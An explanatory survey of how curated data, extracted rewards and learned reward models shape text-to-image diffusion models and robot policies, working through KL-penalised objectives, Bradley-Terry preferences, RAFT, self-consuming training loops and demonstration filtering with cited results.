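# How human judgement enters text-to-image models and robot policies: curated data, extracted rewards and learned rewards

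## The models, the reward, and three places for human judgement

A text-to-image model is a neural network that makes pictures from written descriptions. A behaviour model, or policy, maps observations to actions, for instance a robot's camera images to motor commands. Both are usually trained first to imitate examples. Text-to-image models learn from an enormous collection of captioned pictures, and policies learn from recordings of people or other experts at work. Imitation accounts for most of what these models can do, but it gives them little information about which examples people want more of. Several families of methods add that information, and they differ mainly in where human judgement enters.

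Suppose someone types "three red cups on a wooden table" and the model returns four cups, one of them orange, with a smear where a handle should be. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) attributes faults such as wrong counts, wrong colours, blur and artifacts to broad training data and a loss that has no term for what the user meant. A picture can also be free of errors but dull, a problem that *Emu* (Dai, Hou and colleagues, 2023) aims to fix.

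The second case is a video game. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses recorded matches of *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game. An agent that imitates everyone in the recordings picks up the habits of novices and malicious players as well as those of experts. It can also learn sensible behaviour that a designer doesn't want. Each match begins with a run to one of three jump pads, and human players use all three, but a designer may want an agent that always takes a particular one.

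Training worked in both cases, since the model learned its data. But the training objective may not match what people intend or prefer, as Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) observe for images in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*. A pretrained image model or policy that has not been corrected for this mismatch is called a base model.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most of the image models in this literature are diffusion models, which make a sample by removing noise step by step. Training runs the other way. Take a clean picture $x_0$, draw random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix the two:

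$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The time $t$ sets the proportions of picture and noise in the mixture $x_t$, from almost clean to almost pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the time and the caption $c$, and outputs an estimate $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$ of the noise $\epsilon$. The loss is the squared error, $\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon \rVert^2$, averaged over pictures, times and noise draws. Generation starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the predicted noise. Stable Diffusion, an openly released model on which much of the later work builds, runs this process on a compressed version of the picture, which takes less computation than working on pixels.

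Guessing noise turns out to be a way of learning the shape of the data. Many clean pictures could lie under a given noisy one, and the best guess at the noise averages over them, so subtracting it moves the image towards pictures that were common in training. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, give the relation:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \approx -\sigma_t \nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t \mid c)$$

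The gradient on the right is the diffusion score. It is the direction in which a small change to the noisy picture raises its log probability fastest. A mediocre snapshot may be very probable given the training data, so the score, despite its name, does not measure a picture's quality.

The caption enters simply as an extra input to the network, and on its own it often has too weak a hold. Guidance strengthens it. An early version trained a separate classifier to recognise the condition in noisy images and added the classifier's gradient at each denoising step. Ho and Salimans disliked this partly because following a classifier's gradient looks a lot like an attempt to fool the classifier, a worry that will apply to every reward function as well. Their replacement needs only one network. During training they blank out the condition at random, so that the network learns to denoise both with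 and without it, and during sampling they combine the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$$

With $w = 0$ this is the ordinary conditional model. A larger $w$ exaggerates the difference the caption makes. If both predictions were exact, the result at each noise level would be the score of a distribution proportional to $p(x_t \mid c)\, p(c \mid x_t)^w$, which favours pictures whose captions are easy to guess. Individual samples tend to look better and match the text more closely, but variety falls.

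Guidance therefore already departs from the training distribution on purpose, but it doesn't ensure that people will like the result. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) note in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that a sample can be "on-condition but off-preference". For example, a picture might show the three red cups but still be one that nobody would choose. To correct this during sampling, people add the gradient of some measure of preference to the diffusion score at every step, which can help. But Lai and colleagues show that, with the usual deterministic sampler, the finished samples do not in general follow the distribution the added term was meant to produce, even when every score is exact.

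Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, is now widely used. It mixes picture and noise along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, and the network predicts the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$ along that line instead of the noise. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) treats velocity and diffusion score as equivalent ways of expressing the same prediction, so most of what holds for diffusion models also holds for flow matching. According to *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), flow matching needs fewer runs of the network per sample, and this speed matters when a robot needs its next movement.

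### Policies that imitate

A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task. A demonstration is a trajectory recorded from a person or expert for a policy to copy. In its simplest form, imitation learning is supervised learning on demonstrations, where the network receives what the demonstrator saw and learns to output what the demonstrator did.

The difficulty is that there is often more than one right thing to do. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to get behind a T-shaped block to push it, and can go round on the left or the right. A network that outputs one action and minimises squared error will learn the average of the two, which leads straight into the block. A policy that picks a side afresh at each instant isn't much better, because it keeps switching between them.

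Their answer is to make the policy a diffusion model. A short sequence of future actions replaces the picture, and the robot's recent observations replace the caption. Training adds noise to the demonstrated actions and teaches the network to predict it, with the same squared-error loss as before. At run time the policy starts from random numbers, denoises them into a sequence of actions, executes the first several, then takes new observations and plans again. Because each sample is a whole sequence, the robot can choose either side of the block and stay with that choice. Flow matching is also used in robotics. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes policies of this type, including π0, which take camera images and an instruction in everyday language and turn Gaussian noise into the next sequence of actions.

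A policy that can represent both ways round the block can represent the expert's way and the novice's way just as faithfully, so modelling the data better doesn't make the second opening case easier and arguably makes it worse. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. It also notes that demonstrations have to come from people who are good at the task, but people who could never perform it can often judge the result. Much of the later research relies on this difference.

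### Rewards, and why not to maximise them outright

A reward function turns a judgement into a number. It takes an image (usually with its prompt) or a trajectory and returns a higher number for a better result. For a trajectory, the total reward is often the sum of the rewards at each step. Reinforcement learning methods train a model by letting it act, scoring what it did, and changing its parameters to make high-scoring outcomes more likely.

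Lamba and colleagues treat an image model's denoising as a decision process in which the current noisy image is the state, choosing the next, slightly cleaner image is the action, and the reward comes only when the image is finished. Training must therefore correct a long chain of steps using a single number. If the image has a malformed hand, that number can't be used to tell whether an early or a late step caused it.

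Training a model to get the highest possible expected reward fails, even when the reward is perfect. If one output has the highest reward, the model that maximises expected reward produces that output every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes this argument for language models, but nothing in the argument depends on text. An image model trained this way could produce the same picture of a cat every time, and few people want that, however good the picture is.

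The standard remedy is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the finetuned model's distribution $p$ away from the base model's distribution $p_{\text{base}}$. The objective becomes

$$\max_p \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[r(x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, p_{\text{base}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, p_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\!\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}\right]$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the base model. This problem has an exact solution:

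$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{base}}(x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of $p^*$, the objective becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, p^*)$. The first term does not depend on $p$, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the solution.

Suppose, for example, that for some prompt the base model draws a dull picture 80% of the time and a striking one 20% of the time, with rewards 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, the dull picture keeps its weight of 0.8 and the striking one gets $0.2 \times e \approx 0.54$, so after rescaling the striking picture has a probability of about 40%. That probability is 65% with $\beta = 0.5$ and nearly 100% with $\beta = 0.1$, but only 22% with $\beta = 10$. The odds between any two outputs are the base model's odds multiplied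 by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards.

Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. The penalised objective mostly redistributes probability among outputs the base model can already produce. An output that the base model never produces keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward, and one that appears once in a million samples would need a reward about $13.8\beta$ above the rest to make up half the samples.

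The choice of $\beta$ is also the main defence against reward hacking, in which the reward rises but people would judge the result to be no better, or worse. According to Lai and colleagues, a small $\beta$ concentrates the model on high-reward regions, which reduces variety and increases the risk of hacking, while a large $\beta$ keeps the model safe but misses most of the possible gain. The defence is blunt because the penalty measures only distance from the base model, so it cannot distinguish a move towards better pictures from a move towards pictures that merely exploit a flaw in the reward.

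The formula describes a target that training may fall well short of. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish between a reward that defines the wrong target and optimisation that fails to reach the right one. Poor samples alone are not enough to tell which failure has occurred.

### From comparisons to numbers

Few people can say that a picture deserves 7.3. Most can say which of two they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects the two kinds of statement by assuming that every item has a hidden reward and that only differences matter:

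$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-(r(A) - r(B))\big)}$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance that a person prefers $A$. A gap of 1 in $A$'s favour gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. To fit a reward model, researchers collect pairs with a winner and a loser and minimise $-\log P(\text{winner preferred to loser})$. Training on a pair raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's, strongly if the model ranked the pair wrongly and hardly at all if it already ranked it correctly by a wide margin. Liu and colleagues also describe versions for full rankings and for simple good-or-bad labels, but pairs are the most common form.

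The model gives each item a single number, so it can't represent circular preferences, in which $A$ beats $B$, $B$ beats $C$ and $C$ beats $A$. A gap of zero can mean that all the raters are indifferent, or that half strongly prefer $A$ and half strongly prefer $B$. And if one item wins every comparison, the loss doesn't limit how large its reward can grow. Jelley and colleagues had this last problem, so they added a small penalty on the size of the network's weights. They also rescaled the finished rewards to lie between 0 and 1, after which a gap of 1 no longer means a 73% chance that the higher-reward item is preferred.

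On the original scale, a reward gap of 1 in favour of $A$ corresponds to Bradley-Terry odds of $e$ to 1 that people prefer $A$ to $B$. With $\beta = 1$, the KL-penalised optimum multiplies the base model's odds of producing $A$ over $B$ by the same factor $e$. With a lower $\beta$, the factor is larger than $e$, so finetuning favours $A$ more strongly than the people whose comparisons trained the reward did.

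### Two things people call a prior

In statistics, a prior is the distribution one holds before seeing the evidence. Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimum $p^*$ as a posterior, with $p_{\text{base}}$ as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ in the role of the evidence. Jelley and colleagues also call the imitation-trained policy a "behavioral prior", and Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, describe a diffusion model trained on recorded behaviour as a prior over trajectories that does not take the reward into account.

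A human prior, by contrast, is information about what people want or find natural, put into a model before or during finetuning. In the formula it often appears inside $r$, the term a statistician would treat as evidence. A base policy may contain an excellent statistical prior over how people play a game but almost no information about which way of playing the designer wants.

They also overlap, which is probably why the terms get mixed up. People photograph what they think worth photographing, and demonstrators mostly try to succeed, so the base distribution already contains some human judgement, though it is hard to separate from everything else in the data. Selecting good examples makes that judgement clearer. Measuring new pictures or movements against what a pretrained network has learned is typical also does this, in a different way.

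### Three routes

Human judgement can enter a model through a selection of examples, a reward extracted from an existing network, or a reward trained for the purpose.

| Route | What people supply | What the method computes | What training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated finetuning | Chosen pictures or demonstrations, or a rule for filtering them | The base model's usual loss, on the chosen examples only | The image model or policy |
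| Extracted reward | A goal, as text, an image or a video | A number from a pretrained model, such as a distance between embeddings, a denoising error or a written verdict | Usually nothing in the scoring model; the image model or policy, if the reward then drives training |
| Learned reward | Ratings, comparisons or demonstrations | A number fitted to predict those judgements | First the reward model, then the image model or policy |

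Curated finetuning has no explicit reward, but in an idealised case it fits the same formula as the other methods. Suppose people review the base model's own outputs and keep each output $x$ with probability $a(x)$. Long training on the kept outputs would move the model towards a distribution proportional to $p_{\text{base}}(x)\,a(x)$, which is the KL-penalised optimum for the reward $\beta \log a(x)$. Actual curated sets depart from this ideal because the examples often come from sources other than the base model, and there may be too few to determine a distribution.

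Extracted rewards rely on judgement that a pretrained network has already learned from its training data. Some use embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a network uses to represent images, videos or text. R3M, an image encoder pretrained on video of people doing everyday tasks, can be used to score a robot by the distance between the embedding of its camera view and that of a picture of the goal. Stable Diffusion can also serve as a reward, based on how well an image or a movement fits what the model has learned to denoise. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video with text and outputs text, can be prompted to answer whether the task looks finished. None of these networks was trained to score the task at hand, which saves the work of training a new reward model but can make the scores unreliable.

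*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes much the same distinction between the last two routes, separating rewards learned from people's demonstrations, goals and preferences from rewards that foundation models generate. Some cases are harder to classify. Researchers sometimes have a VLM compare pairs of outcomes and then fit a reward model to its answers, which is how a learned reward is trained, but without a human rater. Nuti and colleagues also train a network without human ratings, to reproduce the difference between the outputs of a base diffusion model and an expert one. A workable test is whether the reward had to fit a person's judgement of the particular task. If it did not, it is an extracted reward.

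Working systems combine these routes. Dai and colleagues filtered images automatically, partly by aesthetic score, before people chose any, so a scoring model helped build a curated set. Jelley and colleagues trained an agent to imitate general play, finetuned it on selected trajectories, and then used reinforcement learning against a Bradley-Terry reward model that took its representations from the agent's own network. The preferences came from a written rule that ranked the agent's attempts, in place of the human raters a game studio would use.

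## Finetuning image models on selected pictures

In curated finetuning, the simplest way to put human judgement into an image model, people choose some pictures and training continues on them with the same loss as before. In 2023, Dai and colleagues at Meta showed that 2,000 pictures can be enough. They trained their model, Emu, on 1.1 billion captioned images and then finetuned it on 2,000 selected ones. Annotators found the finetuned model's pictures better looking than the base model's in more than four comparisons out of five.

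### Choosing Emu's 2,000 pictures

The search began with a pool of billions of images. Automatic filters removed offensive content and pictures that had a low predicted aesthetic score, a lot of overlaid text, or a poor match to their captions according to CLIP, a network that places images and text in a shared embedding space. That left a few hundred million. Limits on size and shape, a classifier that balanced subjects such as portraits, food and landscapes, and signals such as the number of likes reduced the pool to 200,000. The likes are already a form of human judgement, although the people who gave them did not know they were helping to select training images.

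Paid annotators then narrowed the 200,000 pictures in two passes. Generalists cut them to 20,000, trying to remove mediocre pictures without losing good ones. Specialists who understood photography then picked the final 2,000. Their guidelines called for balanced composition, light that comes from an angle and is neither flat nor artificial, vivid colour with strong contrast, and a detailed subject that stands out from an uncluttered background. The specialists also answered looser questions, such as whether the picture told a story and whether it was among the best they had ever seen of its subject. Even a very good black-and-white portrait would be at a disadvantage under these criteria, which Dai and colleagues acknowledge are subjective and depend on culture.

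The team wrote a new caption for every chosen picture and finetuned with batches of 64 for at most 15,000 steps, or up to 480 passes over the set. They ended training while the loss was still falling, because longer training on so few pictures overfits and the model starts to lose its range of subjects. They found the stopping point by trial.

Five annotators per pair chose the more appealing of two images without seeing the prompt. On PartiPrompts, a public set of 1,600 prompts, they preferred the finetuned model, Emu, to its own base model 82.9% of the time and the base model 15.4% of the time. On 2,100 prompts modelled on real user requests, the figures were 91.2% and 7.9%. Against SDXL, then a leading openly released model, Emu won 68.4% and 71.3% of comparisons on the two sets. Other annotators judged which image fitted the prompt better, and they also preferred Emu to its base model,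 by 36.7% to 21.0% on PartiPrompts and 47.9% to 18.5% on the other set, with the rest ties. Dai and colleagues suspect that the handwritten captions led to this improvement, since captions scraped from the web are noisy.

Emu's experiment on set size varied the number of finetuning pictures but kept their quality constant, because the smaller sets were random draws from the same 2,000. It therefore doesn't test the lesson people often cite Emu for, that quality matters more than quantity. The base model won 24.8% of comparisons with SDXL, and this rose to 60.3% with 100 finetuning images, 63.2% with 1,000 and 67.0% with 2,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 images. A hundred photographs can't teach a model what the world looks like, which fits the hypothesis of Dai and colleagues that the base model could already make such pictures and only needed steering towards them.

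### Selection in 2025 and 2026

*Alchemist* (Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues, 2025), from the Russian company Yandex, is a closer test of quality against quantity. The team filtered about 10 billion web images down to 3,350, using a diffusion model for the last and strictest cut. They gave the model a noised copy of each candidate picture and a long prompt of words such as "artistic", "aesthetic" and "complex", then recorded how strongly each word activated the layers that connect text to image. To choose among these activations, they scored 1,000 pictures by hand, split them into a better and a worse group, and kept the activations that best told the groups apart. They then summed those activations to score 300 million images. Human judgement therefore entered the selection through the 1,000 hand-scored pictures and the filter thresholds, which the team also set by hand.

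Startsev and colleagues finetuned five versions of Stable Diffusion on their selected pictures. Three expert annotators judged each pair of images, and the finetuned versions won 57% to 69% of comparisons with their base models on aesthetics and 67% to 81% on complexity. They also won 56% to 60% of comparisons on aesthetics against models finetuned on 3,350 images from LAION-Aesthetics, a public set filtered by a predicted aesthetic score. Both sets had the same number of pictures, so this comparison isolates the effect of which pictures were chosen. Startsev and colleagues also loosened their selection threshold to get sets of about 7,000 and 19,000 pictures. Versions finetuned on the 19,000-picture set clearly lost to those finetuned on the original selection for all five models. Versions finetuned on the 7,000-picture set clearly lost for four models and were about even for the largest,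 Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

Relevance to the prompt hardly changed. The largest model did worse than its base on freedom from defects, winning only 41% of comparisons. Richer scenes give a model more places to make mistakes, and the scoring prompt selected for them by including the word "complex".

Finetuning on chosen pictures is now a routine stage. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) places it directly after pretraining and before any preference optimisation, and puts the final, expert-curated portion of the data at 100,000 to 1 million examples. *SeFi-Image* (2026) used about 650,000 images that met minimum scores for aesthetics, composition, clarity of subject and several other qualities, including an overall score for "training value". *JoyAI-Image* (2026) first continued training on a strictly filtered part of its original data, then finetuned on only thousands of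 samples with detailed human annotations.

*Fine-T2I* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is another open set and much larger, with over 6 million picture-caption pairs, nearly all of them synthetic. A language model wrote the prompts, and two strong image models generated one to three candidates for each. An automatic aesthetic predictor chose among them, keeping only pictures that scored above 5.5, whereas *Lens* (2026) used the same predictor with a threshold of 3 to clean 800 million pretraining images. In *Fine-T2I*, a vision-language model then checked every remaining picture against its prompt and a list of common faults, because Ma and colleagues found that the standard automatic metrics missed small mismatches and artifacts. Automatic scorers behave unpredictably on professional photographs, so they took the set's 168,000 real photographs from sites such as Unsplash and Pexels, where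 people had already selected pictures for quality.

Much of the human judgement in these systems lies in deciding which kinds of picture matter. That decision is about what users will ask for and has little to do with beauty. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing priority areas first, including posters, portraits, game screenshots and anime, and then gathering consistent, high-quality pictures for each. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) describes a last stage with a larger share of portraits and of pictures containing text, both of which are difficult for models.

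Higher-scoring pictures are not always better training material either. In a different paper also called *Alchemist*, Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to rate pretraining images by their effect on an image model's loss on held-out data. The top-rated images were mostly plain objects on white backgrounds, and the model learned these quickly and then gained nothing more from them. Ding and colleagues discarded them, sampled mainly from the middle and lower-middle of the ranking, and got better results from half of a 30-million-image set than from all of it. No person rated the images, and the aim was efficient pretraining rather than taste, but anyone who curates by taking the top-ranked images should probably check what those images show.

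### Why selection acts as a reward

None of these procedures involves an explicit reward during finetuning, but a reviewer who keeps each picture $x$ with probability $a(x)$ has the same effect as the reward $\beta \log a(x)$ under a KL penalty. The reason is Bayes' rule. If the model produces pictures with distribution $p(x)$, the kept ones have the distribution

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,a(x)}{A}, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[a(x)]$$

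where $A$ is the share of all pictures that the reviewer keeps. The training loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of its data, so with enough kept pictures and enough training the model moves from $p$ to $q$. This is the KL-penalised optimum with $a(x)$ in the place of $\exp(r(x)/\beta)$.

A picture's reward is 0 if the reviewer always keeps it, $-0.69\beta$ if the reviewer keeps it half the time, and minus infinity if the reviewer always rejects it.

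Suppose one kind of picture makes up 10% of a model's output, and the reviewer keeps 90% of that kind and 10% of everything else. Out of 100 pictures, the reviewer keeps 9 of the favoured kind and 9 others, so the favoured kind makes up half of the training set and, after training, half of the output. If the same reviewer then selects from 100 new pictures, they keep 45 of the 50 favoured pictures and 5 of the others, and the favoured kind's share rises to 90%. Each round multiplies the odds of the favoured kind by nine. After $t$ rounds, the distribution is proportional to $p(x)\,a(x)^t$, the same as a single round of reward maximisation would give with $\beta$ divided by $t$.

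Emu fits this description only loosely, because its 2,000 images came from the web. The model therefore learned the peculiarities of the web pool along with the annotators' taste. The model that best fits such a small set just reproduces it. Early stopping prevents this by keeping the model near its base, as a KL penalty would, though the number of training steps can't be converted into a value of $\beta$.

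*Z-Image* (2025) describes finetuning as a deliberate narrowing of the model's distribution and warns that rare concepts can vanish in the process. The formula shows how this can happen, because if reviewers keep landscapes more often than diagrams, $a(x)$ acts as an unintended reward for landscapes. *Z-Image* addresses this by balancing the training data so that every concept keeps its share, and the *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar resampling scheme for an image-editing model. Selection then shifts probability towards better landscapes and better diagrams but not from diagrams to landscapes. *LongCat-Next* (2026) gets a similar effect by grouping images by meaning and taking the best one near the centre of each group. Balancing works only for categories that somebody has defined, so selection within "portraits" can still favour one age, one sort of lighting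 or one sort of face.

### RAFT: a reward model does the selecting

A reward model can also select the training data. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), short for "reward ranked finetuning", repeats three steps until the reward stops rising. The current model generates $K$ outputs for each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the current model trains on the highest-scoring output for each prompt.

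Choosing the best of $K$ outputs depends only on how the reward ranks them. Let $F(x)$ be the fraction of the model's outputs for a prompt that score below $x$. Ignoring ties, the choice multiplies the probability of an output with score $x$ by $K\,F(x)^{K-1}$. With $K = 8$, the best output becomes eight times as likely and a median one sixteen times less likely. Doubling all the rewards changes nothing, so the user doesn't have to match $\beta$ to the reward's scale, but a tiny difference in reward counts for as much as a huge one. Where distance from the base model matters, Dong and colleagues subtract $\beta \log(p/p_{\text{base}})$ from each score before ranking, which restores the KL penalty.

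The image experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which produces poor images at 256 by 256 pixels. The reward was the score from the LAION aesthetics predictor, which is built on CLIP embeddings, and the prompts were ten everyday words such as "cat" and "truck". The average aesthetic score on those prompts rose from 4.63 to 6.14. Training took 8.4 minutes on one graphics card. DDPO, a reinforcement learning method that treats every denoising step as a decision, took 415 minutes and reached similar scores.

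The same predictor selected the training pictures and scored the results, so the rise in score is weak evidence that people would like the pictures more. RAFT does offer some protection against reward hacking, but only if someone inspects the selected pictures, which are available before training begins. For example, if the reward model has started giving high scores to oversaturated sunsets, that person will see them among the selected pictures.

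### Training repeatedly on selected output

In the worked example, the favoured kind reached 90% after two rounds, which raises the question of what happens if the rounds continue. The question also applies outside deliberate loops like RAFT. The image service Midjourney shows its users four versions of a picture and lets them enlarge a favourite. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, so anyone who trains on it is training on a model's output after human selection.

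Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the limit. In their model a user sees $K$ outputs and picks output $x_k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}$$

which extends the Bradley-Terry model from two options to $K$. The next model trains on the picks. When $K$ is very large, a round multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales, so $t$ rounds give the KL-penalised optimum with $\beta = 1/t$. Every further round of selection therefore weakens the pull of the original model. With small $K$ the change per round is gentler, since no output can become more than $K$ times as likely.

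For any $K$ of at least 2, they prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises each round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward that the starting model can reach. The rise can stop only when the variance is gone, which means that every output has the same reward. In the limit the model produces only outputs with the top reward, in the same proportions to each other as in the starting model. Variety survives among pictures that tie for first place, and nowhere else.

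The proof assumes that each new model fits its selected data exactly, that the reward has an upper limit and never changes, and, for the final convergence, that the starting model already gives some probability to outputs with the highest reward. Real training doesn't fit exactly, so Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop with an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an airplane, the output turned into airplanes within ten rounds. A second run used the classifier's confidence in its predicted class as the reward. This reward doesn't specify a class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions in the output became more unequal with every round.

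Mixing in real data prevents the collapse. In the example, suppose half of each training set is selected output and half comes from the original distribution, where the favoured kind makes up 10%.

| Round | Selected output only | Half original data |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 90% | 45% |
| 3 | 99% | 49% |
| Limit | 100% | 50% |

Ferbach and colleagues prove the general version. When every round includes real data, the average of $e^r$ stays above its starting value. If the ratio $\lambda$ of selected to real data is also below $1/(K-1)$, the KL divergence from the real data never exceeds $-\log(1-\lambda(K-1))$. This condition means that selected pictures make up less than $1/K$ of the training set, or less than a quarter when users choose among four pictures. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, since the CIFAR-10 classes also stayed nearly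 balanced in a run where a third of the data was selected output.

The theorem says that the loop maximises the reward of whoever does the selecting. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, asked what happens when some of those people act in bad faith, for instance on behalf of a competitor. Let a fraction $\phi$ of the users choose by a different reward $\tilde r$. For large $K$, their result for a single round implies that the average of $e^r$ changes by

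$$(1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e^{r}, e^{\tilde r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

The first term is never negative. If the two rewards tend to agree, the second isn't either, and honest users still get more of what they want. If the rewards conflict, the second term is negative and can outweigh the first, so this improvement is no longer guaranteed. In tests on CIFAR-10, a reward model trained on preference labels selected the images. Flipping 20% of the labels at random made the image model's progress slower and erratic. Flipping a carefully chosen 20% made the image model produce mostly the classes that users liked least. Real data was only a partial defence because it pulled the output back towards the real distribution, not towards what users preferred.

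People's preferences may also change. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let users' preferences drift each round towards the average of the model's current output. Without real data, the system no longer always settles in the same state. Any one output can take over completely, and users come to prefer it, if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model's output and users' preferences. In their CIFAR-10 runs, when users initially preferred airplanes, the model drew airplanes more than 95% of the time after 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, cats took over instead. When 90% of each training set was real data, both runs stayed near an even mix.

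These runs are weaker evidence about drift than they seem. Preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output per round, so after 20 rounds about 82% of the weight was still on the starting preference, and fixed preferences would probably have produced much the same takeover. The theorem that real data leads to a single outcome also doesn't cover these runs. At the sharpness of choice they used, its condition holds only if selected pictures make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training set, and here they made up a tenth. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case. The experiment is still evidence of stability, but the theorem doesn't explain that stability.

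### What a curated set cannot express

A curated set contains only the pictures people accepted. Emu's specialists rejected 18,000 pictures that the generalists had passed. These rejected pictures probably held the most precise information about the specialists' taste, but the finetuning loss didn't use them. The set also doesn't record how good the reviewers thought each picture was, so the best photograph of the 2,000 has the same weight in training as the one that barely got in. If some kind of picture is missing, the reviewers may have disliked it or may never have seen it.

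These points all concern $a(x)$ in the formula. Measuring how strongly reviewers preferred one kind of picture to another requires knowing how many of each kind they saw and how many they kept, but the finished set contains only the pictures they kept. RAFT's scores measure how far the other $K-1$ candidates fell behind the selected one, but the method discards those candidates and their scores.

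The gap matters most for a model's own mistakes. Photographs of people don't include hands with six fingers, so a set of excellent photographs contains nothing that marks a sixth finger as an error, let alone as a worse error than dull lighting. Training on these photographs reduces bad hands only by making good ones more likely. This may partly explain why Startsev and colleagues still got more visible defects from their largest model after finetuning it on pictures they had screened for distortion.

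Comparisons can supply what is missing, as long as they include the model's own output. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes first finetuning the model on a cleaner, balanced subset of the data, then pairing high-quality pictures with the finetuned model's attempts at the same prompts. Automatic scorers picked a winner and a loser in each pair, and the model was trained on both.

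## Finetuning robot policies on selected demonstrations

Robot policies are now trained in much the same two stages as image models, first at length on almost all available data and then briefly on chosen examples. Choosing the examples is harder for robots. A picture that annotators like is already an example of what they want the model to produce, but a demonstration is useful only if the robot does well after copying it, and people often can't tell that by watching.

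### Broad pretraining, then a cleaner set

Many recent policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which start from a vision-language model (VLM) and also learn to output robot actions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) describes how they are usually trained, first on large mixed datasets and then on high-quality demonstrations of particular tasks. Jelley and colleagues trained their video-game agent in the same order.

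*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Physical Intelligence pretrained a robot policy on about 10,000 hours of its own recordings, which covered seven robot set-ups and 68 tasks, and on some open datasets. The company then finetuned the model on a smaller set of demonstrations for each task, from 5 hours for the simplest to 100 or more for the hardest. It wanted the pretraining data to cover as many tasks and ways of behaving as possible, and the finetuning data to show one consistent, fluent strategy.

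A test of the recipe compared three versions of the model on long tasks such as folding crumpled laundry, assembling a cardboard box and packing eggs. One version went through both training stages, one had only the pretraining, and one trained only on the task's own demonstrations. Over ten attempts per task, with partial credit, the version with both stages did best overall and scored more than half the maximum on every task. Pretraining helped most on the hardest tasks.

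The comparison supports training in two stages, but it doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because it doesn't include a version finetuned on unselected demonstrations of the same tasks. The pretraining data also had no examples of several tasks, including the box and the eggs, so the version without finetuning had no training on them. The company's next model, *π0.5* (2025), was pretrained for 280,000 steps and then trained for another 80,000, with the robot data in the second stage limited to successful episodes below a fixed length.

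*GR-RL* (2025), from ByteDance, directly measures what selection adds on a task that even experienced operators fumble, threading a shoelace through the eyelets of a shoe. The team marked the moments in each recording when the operator had to retry, and treated the recording up to each of those moments as an extra failed attempt. They used these failures and the full successes to train a critic, a network that estimates how close an attempt is to success. Its estimate drops when the lace misses the eyelet. The team removed every training example in which the estimate fell by more than a set amount over the next short sequence of actions, then trained the policy to imitate the rest. Success rose from 45.7% with all the demonstrations to 61.6% with the filtered set. Adding mirror-image copies of the data raised it to 72.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 83.3%.

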